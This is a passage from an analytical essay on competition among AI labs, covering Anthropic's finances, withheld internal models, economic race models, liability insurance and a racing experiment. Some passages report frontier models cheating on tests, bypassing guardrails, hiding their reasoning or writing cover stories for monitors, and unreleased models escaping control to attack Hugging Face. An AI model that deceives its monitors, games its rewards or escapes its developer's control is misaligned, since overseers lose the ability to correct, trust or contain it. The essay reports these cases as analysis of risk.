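Choices that force a lab to give up one aim for the other are more informative. Anthropic told investors that demand for compute had historically exceeded its supply, and that it was "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that Anthropic sells less than customers would buy to keep chips for research. If so, it thinks a chip is worth more in research than the revenue it would earn from customers today.

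That inference is reasonable, but the extra value could come from future sales just as easily as from winning a race. Turning customers away for research that could never lead to a product would be much harder to explain commercially. AI that improves AI does have a commercial purpose, because Anthropic expects to lose its business to rivals without it.

### Models that labs keep to themselves

A lab that wants only market share has good reason to sell its best model, since an unreleased model earns no revenue. But a lab that wants a research lead has reasons to keep the model private, because secrecy protects it from distillation and lets the lab use its chips to run the model on its own research instead of for customers.

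An unreleased model is by itself weak evidence of a race to superhuman systems. Every lab has one while it tests a new model before release, and a purely commercial lab might delay a release if rivals would copy the model within weeks. How long a lab holds the model back and what it does with it in the meantime are better evidence of the lab's aims.

Mills's sources gave safety as the reason for Anthropic and OpenAI, saying the companies' strongest models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. This is partly because reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests. More capable models are better at cheating on those tests, and they may bypass safety guardrails if that raises their score.

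Researchers used to catch such behaviour by reading the step-by-step reasoning a model wrote before it answered. The most advanced models now show less of this reasoning, and some have hidden it entirely or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders think the control problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Keeping a model internal makes it harder for criminals to use, but it doesn't stop the model from escaping its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

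Withholding a dangerous model from customers doesn't necessarily slow capability research. If the lab still uses the model to help design its successor, it loses sales but keeps its research speed. Outsiders would see only that a product was missing, while the gap between the lab's public and internal models grew. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining for security reasons is better evidence of caution, because it held up the development of the model itself.

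Some of the people Mills describes would keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. A lab that earned enough this way could finance its research without giving rivals direct access to its best model. But if a rival released an equally strong model to everyone, customers might leave, and the lab would lose revenue whether it had withheld its model for safety or for secrecy. Anthropic has enough cash to survive such a loss for some time, but it made its compute commitments on the assumption that its sales will keep growing.

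## Whether thin margins, customers or liability would hold developers back

Competition could keep Anthropic's sales from growing fast enough to pay for its compute. If rivals copied each new model quickly and sold it for less, labs might run out of money before they built a superhuman system. Labs might also hold back because customers reject unreliable models, because courts make them pay heavily for accidents, or because each lab would rather let another take the risk of going first.

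### Does competition encourage innovation?

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition makes companies innovate more. Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), argued that firms with market power drive much technical progress because they can profit from a new product for long enough to recover its cost. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate because the profits from a better product would partly replace those it already earns.

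Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from innovation because a new product replaces profits it already earns. If a new model would earn $10 billion, a monopolist whose old model earns $6 billion gains only $4 billion by replacing it, while a lab whose old model earns nothing gains the full $10 billion. But if rivals copy the new model so fast that the second lab earns only $3 billion from it, the monopolist has the stronger incentive to build it, as Schumpeter thought.

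Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found evidence for both views. They compared the profit margins and patents of 311 British companies between 1973 and 1994, and found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, in an upside-down U. They explain this by how close the rivals are. Competition reduces what level firms earn by staying level, so each has more to gain from pulling ahead. But it also reduces what a firm that is behind would earn by catching up, so that firm tries less.

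Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level, so thin margins on current models could push them to build better ones. The British data can't show how thin margins would have to get before AI labs gave up, and few of the companies studied faced rivals that could copy a product within months.

### How much cheap models could take

Amazon released Ergo, a cheap competing model with open weights, on December 1, 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent.

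Whether Ergo is the better buy depends on what a failure costs. Suppose an attempt costs $10 with Opus and $1 with Ergo. If a programmer has to fix every failed task, Opus is cheaper overall when a fix costs more than $45. But a customer who can detect failures automatically could try Ergo first and send only the failed tasks to Opus. The average cost would fall from $10 to $4.50 a task, and Anthropic would lose 65 percent of its revenue from that customer.

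American companies also use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to customize. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The House chairmen want to bar these models from federal contract work, which would protect American labs from some competition.

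In June, Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's revenue has still kept growing since then.

A frontier model can still pay for itself if its advantage lasts long enough. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to twelve months, meaning that half of the lead disappears in that time. If the extra profit from a new model faded at a steady rate too, its total would be:

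total extra profit = extra profit per month at launch × half-life in months ÷ 0.69

A model that initially brought in an extra $3 billion a month would earn about $26 billion in total if that extra income halved every six months, but only $13 billion if it halved every three. If the model cost $20 billion to develop, faster copying would turn its profit into a loss.

However, profits may fade more slowly than benchmark leads. PitchBook points out that customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release software, so replacing it takes more work than choosing a different model from a menu.

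### Investors are still paying

Anthropic's large reported losses come mostly from accounting charges, so they don't show that frontier AI already loses enormous amounts of money. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion alongside that revenue. Mowshowitz explains that the loss arose because Anthropic's stock rose in value, which forced the company to revalue notes that convert into shares. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) attributes $34 billion of the $42 billion loss in 2025 to an accounting charge.

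Published totals for Anthropic's future commitments vary widely. Dina counts $518 billion in compute commitments that the company largely can't cancel, while Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes the business as thriving, but with a "$441 billion asterisk". Whichever figure is used, Anthropic and its investors are betting that better models will earn far more than current ones.

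Even if thin margins bankrupted an AI lab, its research wouldn't necessarily end. Global Crossing, which built undersea fibre-optic cables, went bankrupt in 2002, and its cables kept carrying data under new owners. Another company could likewise buy a bankrupt lab's chips and models and hire its staff.

Some companies also have reasons to build AI models that earn little by themselves. Nvidia is reportedly developing open models that would compete with Anthropic's, and an analyst interviewed by Morningstar notes that Nvidia can offer them cheaply because its main aim is to sell chips. Cheap models would push down Anthropic's prices and increase demand for Nvidia's products.

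Nvidia and Amazon don't need a superhuman system to sell chips or cloud services, though. If most customers were satisfied with a cheap model, the most advanced models might not earn enough to pay for their successors. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the market share that such "good enough" AI will capture is very uncertain. A lab could escape this competition by building models for work that cheap ones can't do, such as running a research project for months. Competition would then stop the labs only if the next advance was too expensive or if rivals copied it too quickly.

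### Which failures customers punish

Labs have a selfish reason to prevent harm to their own customers, but Askell and colleagues point out that this incentive works well only if customers know how safe each product is. A company that expects to sell to the same people for years also has a reason to protect its reputation.

Customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex AI model, just as airline passengers can't inspect a plane's software. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor method when the first accident might be irreversible. The developer may not know how dangerous its model is either, and an overconfident company will skip precautions it would otherwise have paid for.

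Pressure from customers depends partly on who they are. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious than individual consumers, which should affect Anthropic strongly because most of its revenue comes from businesses. But a company that uses a model only internally has no outside customers to satisfy.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that fierce competition should make AI companies invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. His example is hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They make businesses reluctant to use AI for important work, so a lab that eliminated them would win customers. The same reasoning doesn't apply to rare catastrophes, because preventing something customers have never experienced brings no reliable advantage over rivals.

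Trout classifies accidents by their size and by whether they harm customers or outsiders. The first three columns of the table use his categories and examples, and the last applies his argument to each.

| Accident | Victims | Example | Pressure to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | Customers | A chatbot gives bad advice | Customers notice and leave |
| Small and frequent | Outsiders | A model reproduces copyrighted text | The copyright owner can sue |
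| Rare and very large | Customers | A coding agent's mistake shuts down a major platform | Customers can sue, but can't judge the risk beforehand |
| Rare and very large | Outsiders | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes | Victims can sue if the company can still pay |

The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face a year later, which came from work that customers could not see.

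As evidence that labs neglect rare catastrophes, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey shows that researchers think this work is neglected, but not that competition is the reason.

### Volkswagen and Boeing

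Companies in older industries have taken serious risks and kept their customers. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an essay by opponents of building superintelligence, gives two examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers downplayed flaws they knew about in the 737 MAX's flight control system, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The essay attributes both scandals to pressure to bring high-performance products to market sooner and more cheaply than rivals. Both companies remain giants in highly competitive industries.

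Volkswagen and Boeing illustrate different kinds of market failure. Volkswagen's customers got the cars they wanted, and the extra pollution mostly harmed other people, so buyers had little selfish reason to investigate. The flaw in Boeing's aircraft killed people on board, so airlines had strong reason to want it fixed, but they depended on Boeing and its regulators to tell them about it.

Survival doesn't prove that cutting corners paid off. The essay mentions massive settlements and damage to both brands, and either company might have done better by being honest. Two famous survivors are also a biased sample. Takata, whose defective airbags killed drivers and passengers, went bankrupt in 2017. The two survivors' cases are still good evidence that the prospect of punishment doesn't always prevent reckless decisions, even at companies with a lot to lose.

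AI customers have sometimes been forgiving too. The essay reproduces a July 2025 headline about xAI winning a US Defense Department contract while a version of its Grok chatbot was still calling itself Hitler. CNAS would expect a buyer like the Pentagon to be cautious.

In many established industries, companies don't race to the bottom on safety even though speed is valuable. Askell and colleagues give the example of drug development, and think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure together make companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Regulators can keep a drug off the market until its maker shows it is safe enough. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, Boeing had to fix it before airlines could fly passengers in it again, but the company kept building planes.

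### Liability and insurance

Liability works badly when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Trout expected this to be the main problem with holding AI companies liable, but concluded that it wasn't. He doesn't think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He suspects that startups fear falling behind more than a lawsuit over a disaster that may never happen. A company with those priorities may spend even less on safety than you would expect from its limited assets.

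Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes. Insurance turns a possible future loss into a yearly premium, which the insurer can lower for companies that take precautions. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

The cost of liability insurance alone would probably not slow a large lab. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover losses of up to around $20 billion. If a lab had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a loss that large, the expected cost would be $200 million a year. That is about a quarter of 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, though the premium would be higher to cover the insurer's own costs and profit.

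The insurer's conditions could matter more than its premiums. It could inspect the lab, require certain tests and refuse coverage if the lab skipped them. If the law required insurance, the lab would have to comply or stop operating. Trout hopes that a single specialized insurer, ideally owned by the labs, would also pay for safety research that no lab wants to fund because its rivals would benefit too.

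Trout bases this partly on American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners realized that one company's mistake could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer that now requires membership in the institute. Trout considers the result an unusually effective case of self-regulation, supported by a government regulator that could revoke a plant's licence. But the Three Mile Island plant already had liability insurance at the time, so insurance alone had not been enough to prevent the accident.

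Nuclear power also shows how an accident can hold an industry back. Three Mile Island slowed the expansion of American nuclear power, and Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years after the 2011 Fukushima accident. An AI disaster could provoke a similar reaction. The disaster would have to be serious enough to change public policy but small enough to recover from, and labs can't rely on the first one being that size.

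### Letting a rival go first

A lab may also delay a launch to learn from a rival's accident rather than have its own. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that already have an AI product and must decide when to launch it. Each can launch in the first of two periods, or test first and launch in the second. An unsafe product causes an accident in the period it launches, and the firm then withdraws it.

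For example, suppose a safe product earns 100 in each period, an unsafe one causes a loss of 550, and firms that sell at the same time split the profit or loss. The technology has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and the firms' products are so similar that both are safe or both are unsafe. Launching without testing therefore loses an average of 30 in the first period, because the expected gain is 80 (80 percent of 100) and the expected loss is 110 (20 percent of 550).

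If testing catches every unsafe product and both firms wait, each can expect to earn 40. If both launch immediately, each can expect only 25. But if a firm that launches first keeps 90 percent of the later market, launching alone earns it 42 and leaves its rival with 8. Each firm then does better by launching early whatever the other does, so both launch and get 25 instead of 40. This race to the bottom happens even though the runner-up still has customers.

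Firms may also wait when an early launch would earn them more together. Suppose the first firm to launch would keep 60 percent of the later market, and testing catches only 80 percent of unsafe products, so an early launch would reveal something that testing might miss. The two firms would earn a total of 50 if one or both launched early, compared with about 40 if both waited. But a firm that launched alone would get only 18, while its rival would learn from the result and get 32. Each would get about 20 if both waited, so neither would go first.

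The table shows how the outcome depends on the first firm's advantage and the quality of testing.

| First firm's share of the later market | Unsafe products caught by testing | What the firms do | What would earn them most together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | All | Both launch early | Both wait |
| 75% | All | Each does what it expects the other to do | Both wait |
| 60% | All | Both wait | Both wait |
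| 60% | 80% | Both wait | One or both launch early |

In the second row, both firms may launch early only because they fear missing out. Choi and colleagues find that this fear greatly widens the range of conditions under which firms can race.

Similar technology makes a race more likely. If one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too, so a firm gains more by launching before a rival that will also be selling. If the two products' faults were unrelated, both would be safe only 64 percent of the time. Launching early would then no longer be the better response to every choice the rival could make, assuming that the first firm took a 90 percent share and testing were perfect. But similarity also lets a firm learn more about its own product from a rival's launch, so it encourages waiting when testing is unreliable and the first firm's advantage is small.

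More dangerous technology tends to discourage early launches. In one set of calculations, Choi and colleagues assume that an accident costs a firm as much as a safe product earns in one period. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises above 50 percent, the main problem changes from launching too early to waiting too long. Above about 73 percent, both firms wait, which also gives them the highest combined earnings.

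Choi and colleagues also work out how much liability a firm should face. If a safe product earns its maker 100 and gives customers a further 300 in benefits, the firm receives a quarter of the total benefit. It should then pay a quarter of the harm from an accident, or 550 if the accident did 2,200 of damage. A firm that paid for all the harm but received only part of the benefit would be too cautious. Even with the correct liability, the firms in the first row of the table would still launch too early, because they would still be rewarded for being first.

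One of their proposed remedies is public support for open-weight models, which would give customers alternatives to the leader's product and reduce its advantage. Cheap models such as Ergo might therefore make labs less eager to rush a launch, even while price competition pushes them to develop something better. But the paper assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, and a developer can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

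### Launching a model and building one

The firms in Choi and colleagues' model have already built their technology, so their caution only affects when they sell it. A real lab could wait for a rival's launch while training its next model and using the current one for research. Labs might also wait to copy a rival's expensive discovery instead of funding their own, which would slow development itself. But if one well-funded lab refused to wait, the others would have something to copy.

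Customer pressure can delay a product without slowing capability research. If businesses refuse to buy an unreliable agent, the lab may postpone the launch to fix it. That will slow research if the lab needs the revenue or moves researchers to the repair. Otherwise, the lab can continue toward a superhuman system that it doesn't intend to sell.

Liability extends further because a victim can sue over an accident during training or testing, as well as one caused by a product. It could therefore push a lab to secure its internal models better, or to delay training until it had. It would stop the lab from building the models only if the expected damages exceeded the expected gain, or if an insurer or regulator could refuse permission before training began.

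Lack of money is the most direct obstacle to building, because a lab must pay for chips and researchers whether or not it ever sells the result. But it could take years for falling prices alone to stop Anthropic's research. Its cash in October would cover more than seven quarters of spending at the third-quarter rate even if it sold nothing, and it raised almost as much again in November. Its spending is rising, so the money would run out sooner than that rate implies, but a price war would still leave it with some revenue.

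## How the number of competitors affects speed and risk

A long price war would probably bankrupt the weakest labs first and leave only a few rich ones. Economists disagree about whether the remaining labs would then be more careful.

More competitors may make disaster more likely. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner can take only as many safety precautions as its lead over the second team allows. With more teams, the second-best is likely to be closer to the best. In one case, the model's risk of disaster is 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three and 80 percent with four.

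### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of them to speed, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

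The paper also identifies a critical market size above which the firms race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected payoff for them. Below that size, the expected payoff is positive.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. A firm's chance of being first equals its share of all spending on speed. The chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe equals the fraction of its own resources it spends on speed. If the firms are equally large and don't mind waiting, the outcomes are as follows.

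| Number of firms | Resources spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff for a firm that spends nothing on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | −20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −25 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | −27 |
| 6 | 29% | −18 | −29 |

Smaller firms have more to gain from hurrying. One of two equal firms already has a 50% chance of winning, so it can gain at most another 50 percentage points, whereas one of six equal firms can gain about 83. A firm's own carelessness also matters only if that firm wins, which happens less often when there are more firms.

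With four firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that stopped trying would still face the 27 percent risk created by the other three and give up its chance of the prize, so its expected payoff would fall from −9 to −27. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026): a catastrophe would hit the firms whether they raced or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's two labs deploy at an expected loss for a similar reason.

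In this example, the critical number of firms has a simple formula:

critical number = 2 + value of the prize ÷ cost of a catastrophe to each firm

If a catastrophe cost each firm ten times the value of the prize, the critical number would be 2.1, and even three firms would race at an expected loss. They would also be more careful, spending only 6 percent of their resources on speed.

### Whether richer firms are safer

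In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical market size, but it makes AGI more dangerous when the number is above it.

Impatience can produce this reversal. Suppose the firms in the example discount future gains and losses by 5 percent a year, and a firm that spent everything on speed would take ten years on average to build AGI. Two firms would expect to profit from AGI and want it soon, so they would put 23 percent of their resources into speed. If each became ten times richer, AGI would arrive quickly anyway, so hurrying would save less time and they would cut that share to 21 percent.

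When six firms compete, they expect to lose from AGI and would like to postpone it, so they hold back a little on speed. With more resources, AGI arrives sooner whatever any one firm does, so each firm gains less by holding back, and the share spent on speed rises from 28 to 29 percent. With exactly three firms, the share stays at 25 percent.

These changes are small, but their direction matters for policy. A tax on chips might make a crowded industry safer and a concentrated one more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and better models. But nobody knows the critical number for real labs, because it depends on how severe and how likely those labs think a catastrophe would be.

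### When two rivals are the worst case

A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that competitors can be most reckless when there are two of them, and that adding more makes them safer.

His players choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but past some unknown point it kills everyone. One of his examples is the fear during the Second World War that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If that were possible, the danger would depend on the most powerful bomb anyone tested, and testing a smaller one as well would not add to it.

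Let *N* be the number of players, *a* the contest sensitivity and *v* the value of winning divided by the cost of a catastrophe. Polborn's condition for a stable level of restriction can be written in terms of this quantity:

pressure to loosen = *a*(*N* − 1)*v* ÷ (*N*(*N* + *v*))

Suppose the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and *a* is 10, so that a technology 10 percent more powerful has 2.6 to 1 odds of beating a single rival's. For two players, the pressure is 0.24, which means they will keep loosening restrictions until another 1 percent would reduce everyone's chance of survival by at least 0.24 percent. For ten players, the pressure is 0.09, so they can settle on tighter restrictions.

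Polborn's model differs from the later paper in whose safety choices determine the risk. In Polborn's model, a firm that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the overall risk, however many rivals it has. As the number of firms grows, its chance of gaining from this shrinks, but its expected loss from the added risk of death doesn't. In a race where only the winner's safety counts, a careless firm adds to the danger only if it wins, so its expected gain and loss both shrink as more firms compete.

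Two players are the worst case only if they value winning no more than avoiding a catastrophe. If they valued winning ten times as much, the pressure would peak at four players.

A large number of labs might also include an unusually reckless one. Polborn finds that all players end up with the same restrictions even if they value winning differently, and that the player who values winning most determines which levels of restriction are stable. More cautious players follow because their own restraint no longer protects them. A fifth lab could therefore make the other four less careful if its owner wanted to win much more than they did, even though five equally motivated labs would be safer than four.

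### Adding labs that bring their own chips

Neither paper's model exactly matches how resources are divided in the real industry. A new AI lab may hire researchers from existing labs, but it can also raise new money and buy additional chips. Gan models entry with new resources by giving every lab its own compute, so a newcomer takes none from the others.

The table shows how Gan's main case changes with the number of labs, starting with the threshold that the benefit of a month's delay must exceed.

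| Labs | Hurdle, per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Each additional lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from. It also increases the hazard externality, the part of the danger that each lab ignores. A fifth lab makes no further difference because four labs already devote as much compute to capability research as the model allows.

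Gan assumes that every lab keeps a business of the same size if it loses, so each newcomer makes the industry more valuable. If the labs instead divided a fixed amount, with half always going to the winner, the number of labs would matter even more. The hurdle would then be about 4.3 percent for two labs and 12.3 percent for four.

These figures also assume that four labs working at a given speed are no more dangerous in total than two. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect on incentives, but it is implausible for accidents during training, because each additional lab training powerful models is another place from which a model could escape.

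Gan therefore also gives each lab's work a fixed hazard, so that an extra lab adds danger of its own. The formula for this version gives hurdles of 7.5, 8.3, 8.0 and 7.5 percent for two, three, four and five labs. With more than three labs, each one slows down as others join. Every newcomer reduces an existing lab's chance of winning the prize but not the business that lab would keep if it lost, so the lab has relatively more to protect. The newcomer also does not let the lab ignore more of the danger the lab creates.

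More labs still make the world less safe in this version. Five labs have the same hurdle as two and would choose the same speed, but would create two and a half times as much cumulative hazard. Gan finds that total risk rises with each lab added, from one to five, so the industry can become more dangerous even if individual labs become more careful.

### If every lab published its findings

In Gan's model, several labs could compete without racing if each published all its capability findings immediately. A discovery would then help a lab's rivals as much as the lab that made it, so no lab could improve its chance of winning the prize by doing more research.

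Publication would also make each lab take the whole danger into account. With three labs, each does a third of any extra research, and that research brings forward both the payoff and the danger for all three. A lab deciding whether to do more therefore weighs the payoff against the danger in the same way as someone setting a common speed for the industry. The labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent instead of 75 percent.

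In practice, the developer of an open-weight model can publish the model's parameters without explaining how it trained the model, and it can wait until it has something better. Gan's contest formula implies that a three-month lead gives a lab odds of 1.25 to 1 against an otherwise equal rival, so publishing every finding three months late would restore some of the incentive to hurry. A lab that keeps part of its research private has the same incentive for that part. Gan also points out that foreign rivals could use the published findings, but does not model this.

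A lab also wouldn't want to be the first to publish everything. If Anthropic did so while OpenAI and Google kept their work secret, it would give away its lead and learn nothing in return. Publication would also help people who want to misuse AI, a risk that Gan's model omits because it covers only the danger from AI that its developers fail to control. Gan's result is useful mainly for showing that this danger comes from competing with private discoveries. It gives little reason to expect today's open-weight releases to slow anyone down.

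### The benefits of having rivals

Customers would lose something if the industry slowed down. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe how much customers have gained from competition. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens, or fragments of words, for its o3 model, then in 2025 released the more capable GPT-5 at $1.25. Goldstein and Salib also argue that several companies should invest heavily in different research methods because nobody can predict which will work. That argument could apply to safety research too, especially if labs share what they learn.

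A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two could, such as a local water network. AI may not be one, even though training a model is expensive and answering another question is cheap, because the cost of training matters only in relation to the size of the market. Goldstein and Salib cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025. They add that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. This decline makes it easier for a second company to compete with the first.

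However, they don't want the market to be as competitive as possible, because they expect innovation to peak at a moderate level of competition. They base this on the work of the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, and Aghion and colleagues found such a peak among British companies. They think the AI industry might be close to that peak. About four companies compete at the frontier and can charge high prices for a few months, until cheaper models catch up.

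Goldstein and Salib's argument supports some market power, but its measure of success is how fast AI improves. In the models of dangerous races, the same speed is a harm. Four frontier labs might be about right if stronger AI systems are safe, but if the next few advances could cause a catastrophe, the number of labs that produces them fastest may be the worst. The argument therefore can't settle how many labs there should be without an estimate of the danger.

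Caution can also do harm. An essay from the Civitas Institute compares AI with medicine, where strict approval rules can prevent harm from new drugs but also deny patients treatments that would have saved them. It argues that regulators tend to overlook the harm from withholding treatments, and warns against protecting established companies through mergers or regulation.

### Concentrated power

Reducing the number of labs could replace the danger of a race with the danger of a single winner. If one company had the only superhuman system, no rival would have comparable AI to detect or resist its abuses. Trout cites a warning that a company with a decisive advantage could turn its economic dominance into political control, and even a world dictatorship.

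AI companies could become very powerful even if their profits were low. Goldstein and Salib imagine that in 2045 four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1 percent as profit, because competition holds down their prices. Most of the wealth created by AI would go to other people. The four companies would still do about 6 percent of the world's economic work, and Goldstein and Salib accept that they would be immensely powerful. Competition regulators who look only for high prices might find nothing wrong.

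A monopoly wouldn't guarantee caution, since better technology is profitable even without rivals. A single lab would at least have time to spare, but its owners would decide whether to use it for safety, and customers who disliked their choices would have no other lab to switch to.

Two labs might be enough to prevent one from dominating, and two do better than three in Gan's figures. But in Polborn's model, two is the worst number when the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of winning. The three models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about how risks combine, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to test them against.

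### Labs founded to make AI safer

OpenAI and Anthropic both added to the number of competitors partly because their founders worried about safety. Goldstein and Salib point out that in 2017 Google had far more money and computing power than any startup and looked like the obvious future monopolist. OpenAI already existed as an alternative. In emails from 2015 that became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sam Altman told Musk that humanity probably couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

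The founders of Anthropic made a similar judgment about OpenAI six years later. They left partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety, and Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Sutskever also left OpenAI and then co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Each new lab was meant to be more careful than the existing ones, but it also increased the number of competitors.

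The founding of Anthropic fits both kinds of model. At first, it divided a fixed pool, because its founders would otherwise have been working at OpenAI or somewhere similar. It then attracted enormous investments and ordered chips on a scale no startup could have afforded in 2021, which is closer to Gan's labs with their own compute. Some of that money would surely have gone to OpenAI or Google if Anthropic hadn't existed, so not all of it was an addition to the race.

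A careful newcomer can make a race safer, but only if its caution outweighs the risk added by an extra competitor. In the example with two firms, the chance of catastrophe was 20 percent, and a third firm that behaved like the others raised it to 25 percent. If the third firm instead promises to spend only 10 percent of its resources on speed, and keeps its promise, the other two spend 22 percent and the risk is again about 20 percent. The newcomer's caution does little more than offset the risk added by its entry, because a firm that hurries so much less than its rivals wins only 19 percent of the time.

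Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a cautious public developer, which they find can improve welfare in some circumstances. UChicago Harris explains that a government project that put safety first could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. It would have an advantage over a private lab because it wouldn't need customers to fund its research.

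Anthropic needs customers, and by late 2026 it was earning more than OpenAI. That position gives it far more influence over the industry than a small, slow lab would have. But other labs are now trying to catch up with it, so any good it does by example has to outweigh the harm of pushing them to move faster.

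## What experiments and company conduct show about competitive pressure

A lab that has fallen behind may take more risks than one that leads. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by having people race each other for money. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each ran an imaginary company that competed with one other player's company to develop a technology.

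In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, and players who tied split it. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback that wiped out the prize and everything earned along the way. For a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Choosing it in half of the rounds halved the chance. The loser kept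 their earnings and faced no risk of a setback.

These rules give the following average payoffs to players who never change their choice.

| Player | Rival | 10% group | 60% group | 90% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

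In the 10 percent group, Unsafe was the better choice whatever the rival did. In the other two groups, a player who had to stick to one choice would do best by matching the rival. But players could switch at any time, and a lead of half a step was enough to win the whole prize. A player in the 90 percent group who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who never did, would win, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. That player could expect 99 points, compared with 59 from staying Safe.

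### What people did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people in the 90 percent group would be more careful than people in the 60 percent group, and that a person's general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction came true. However, people in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others. The paper's statistical tests and discussion both indicate that people took fewer risks when a setback was more likely, although one figure caption states the opposite.

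The effect in the paper's title came from looking for patterns after the experiment, which makes chance findings more likely. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. This result was narrowly statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

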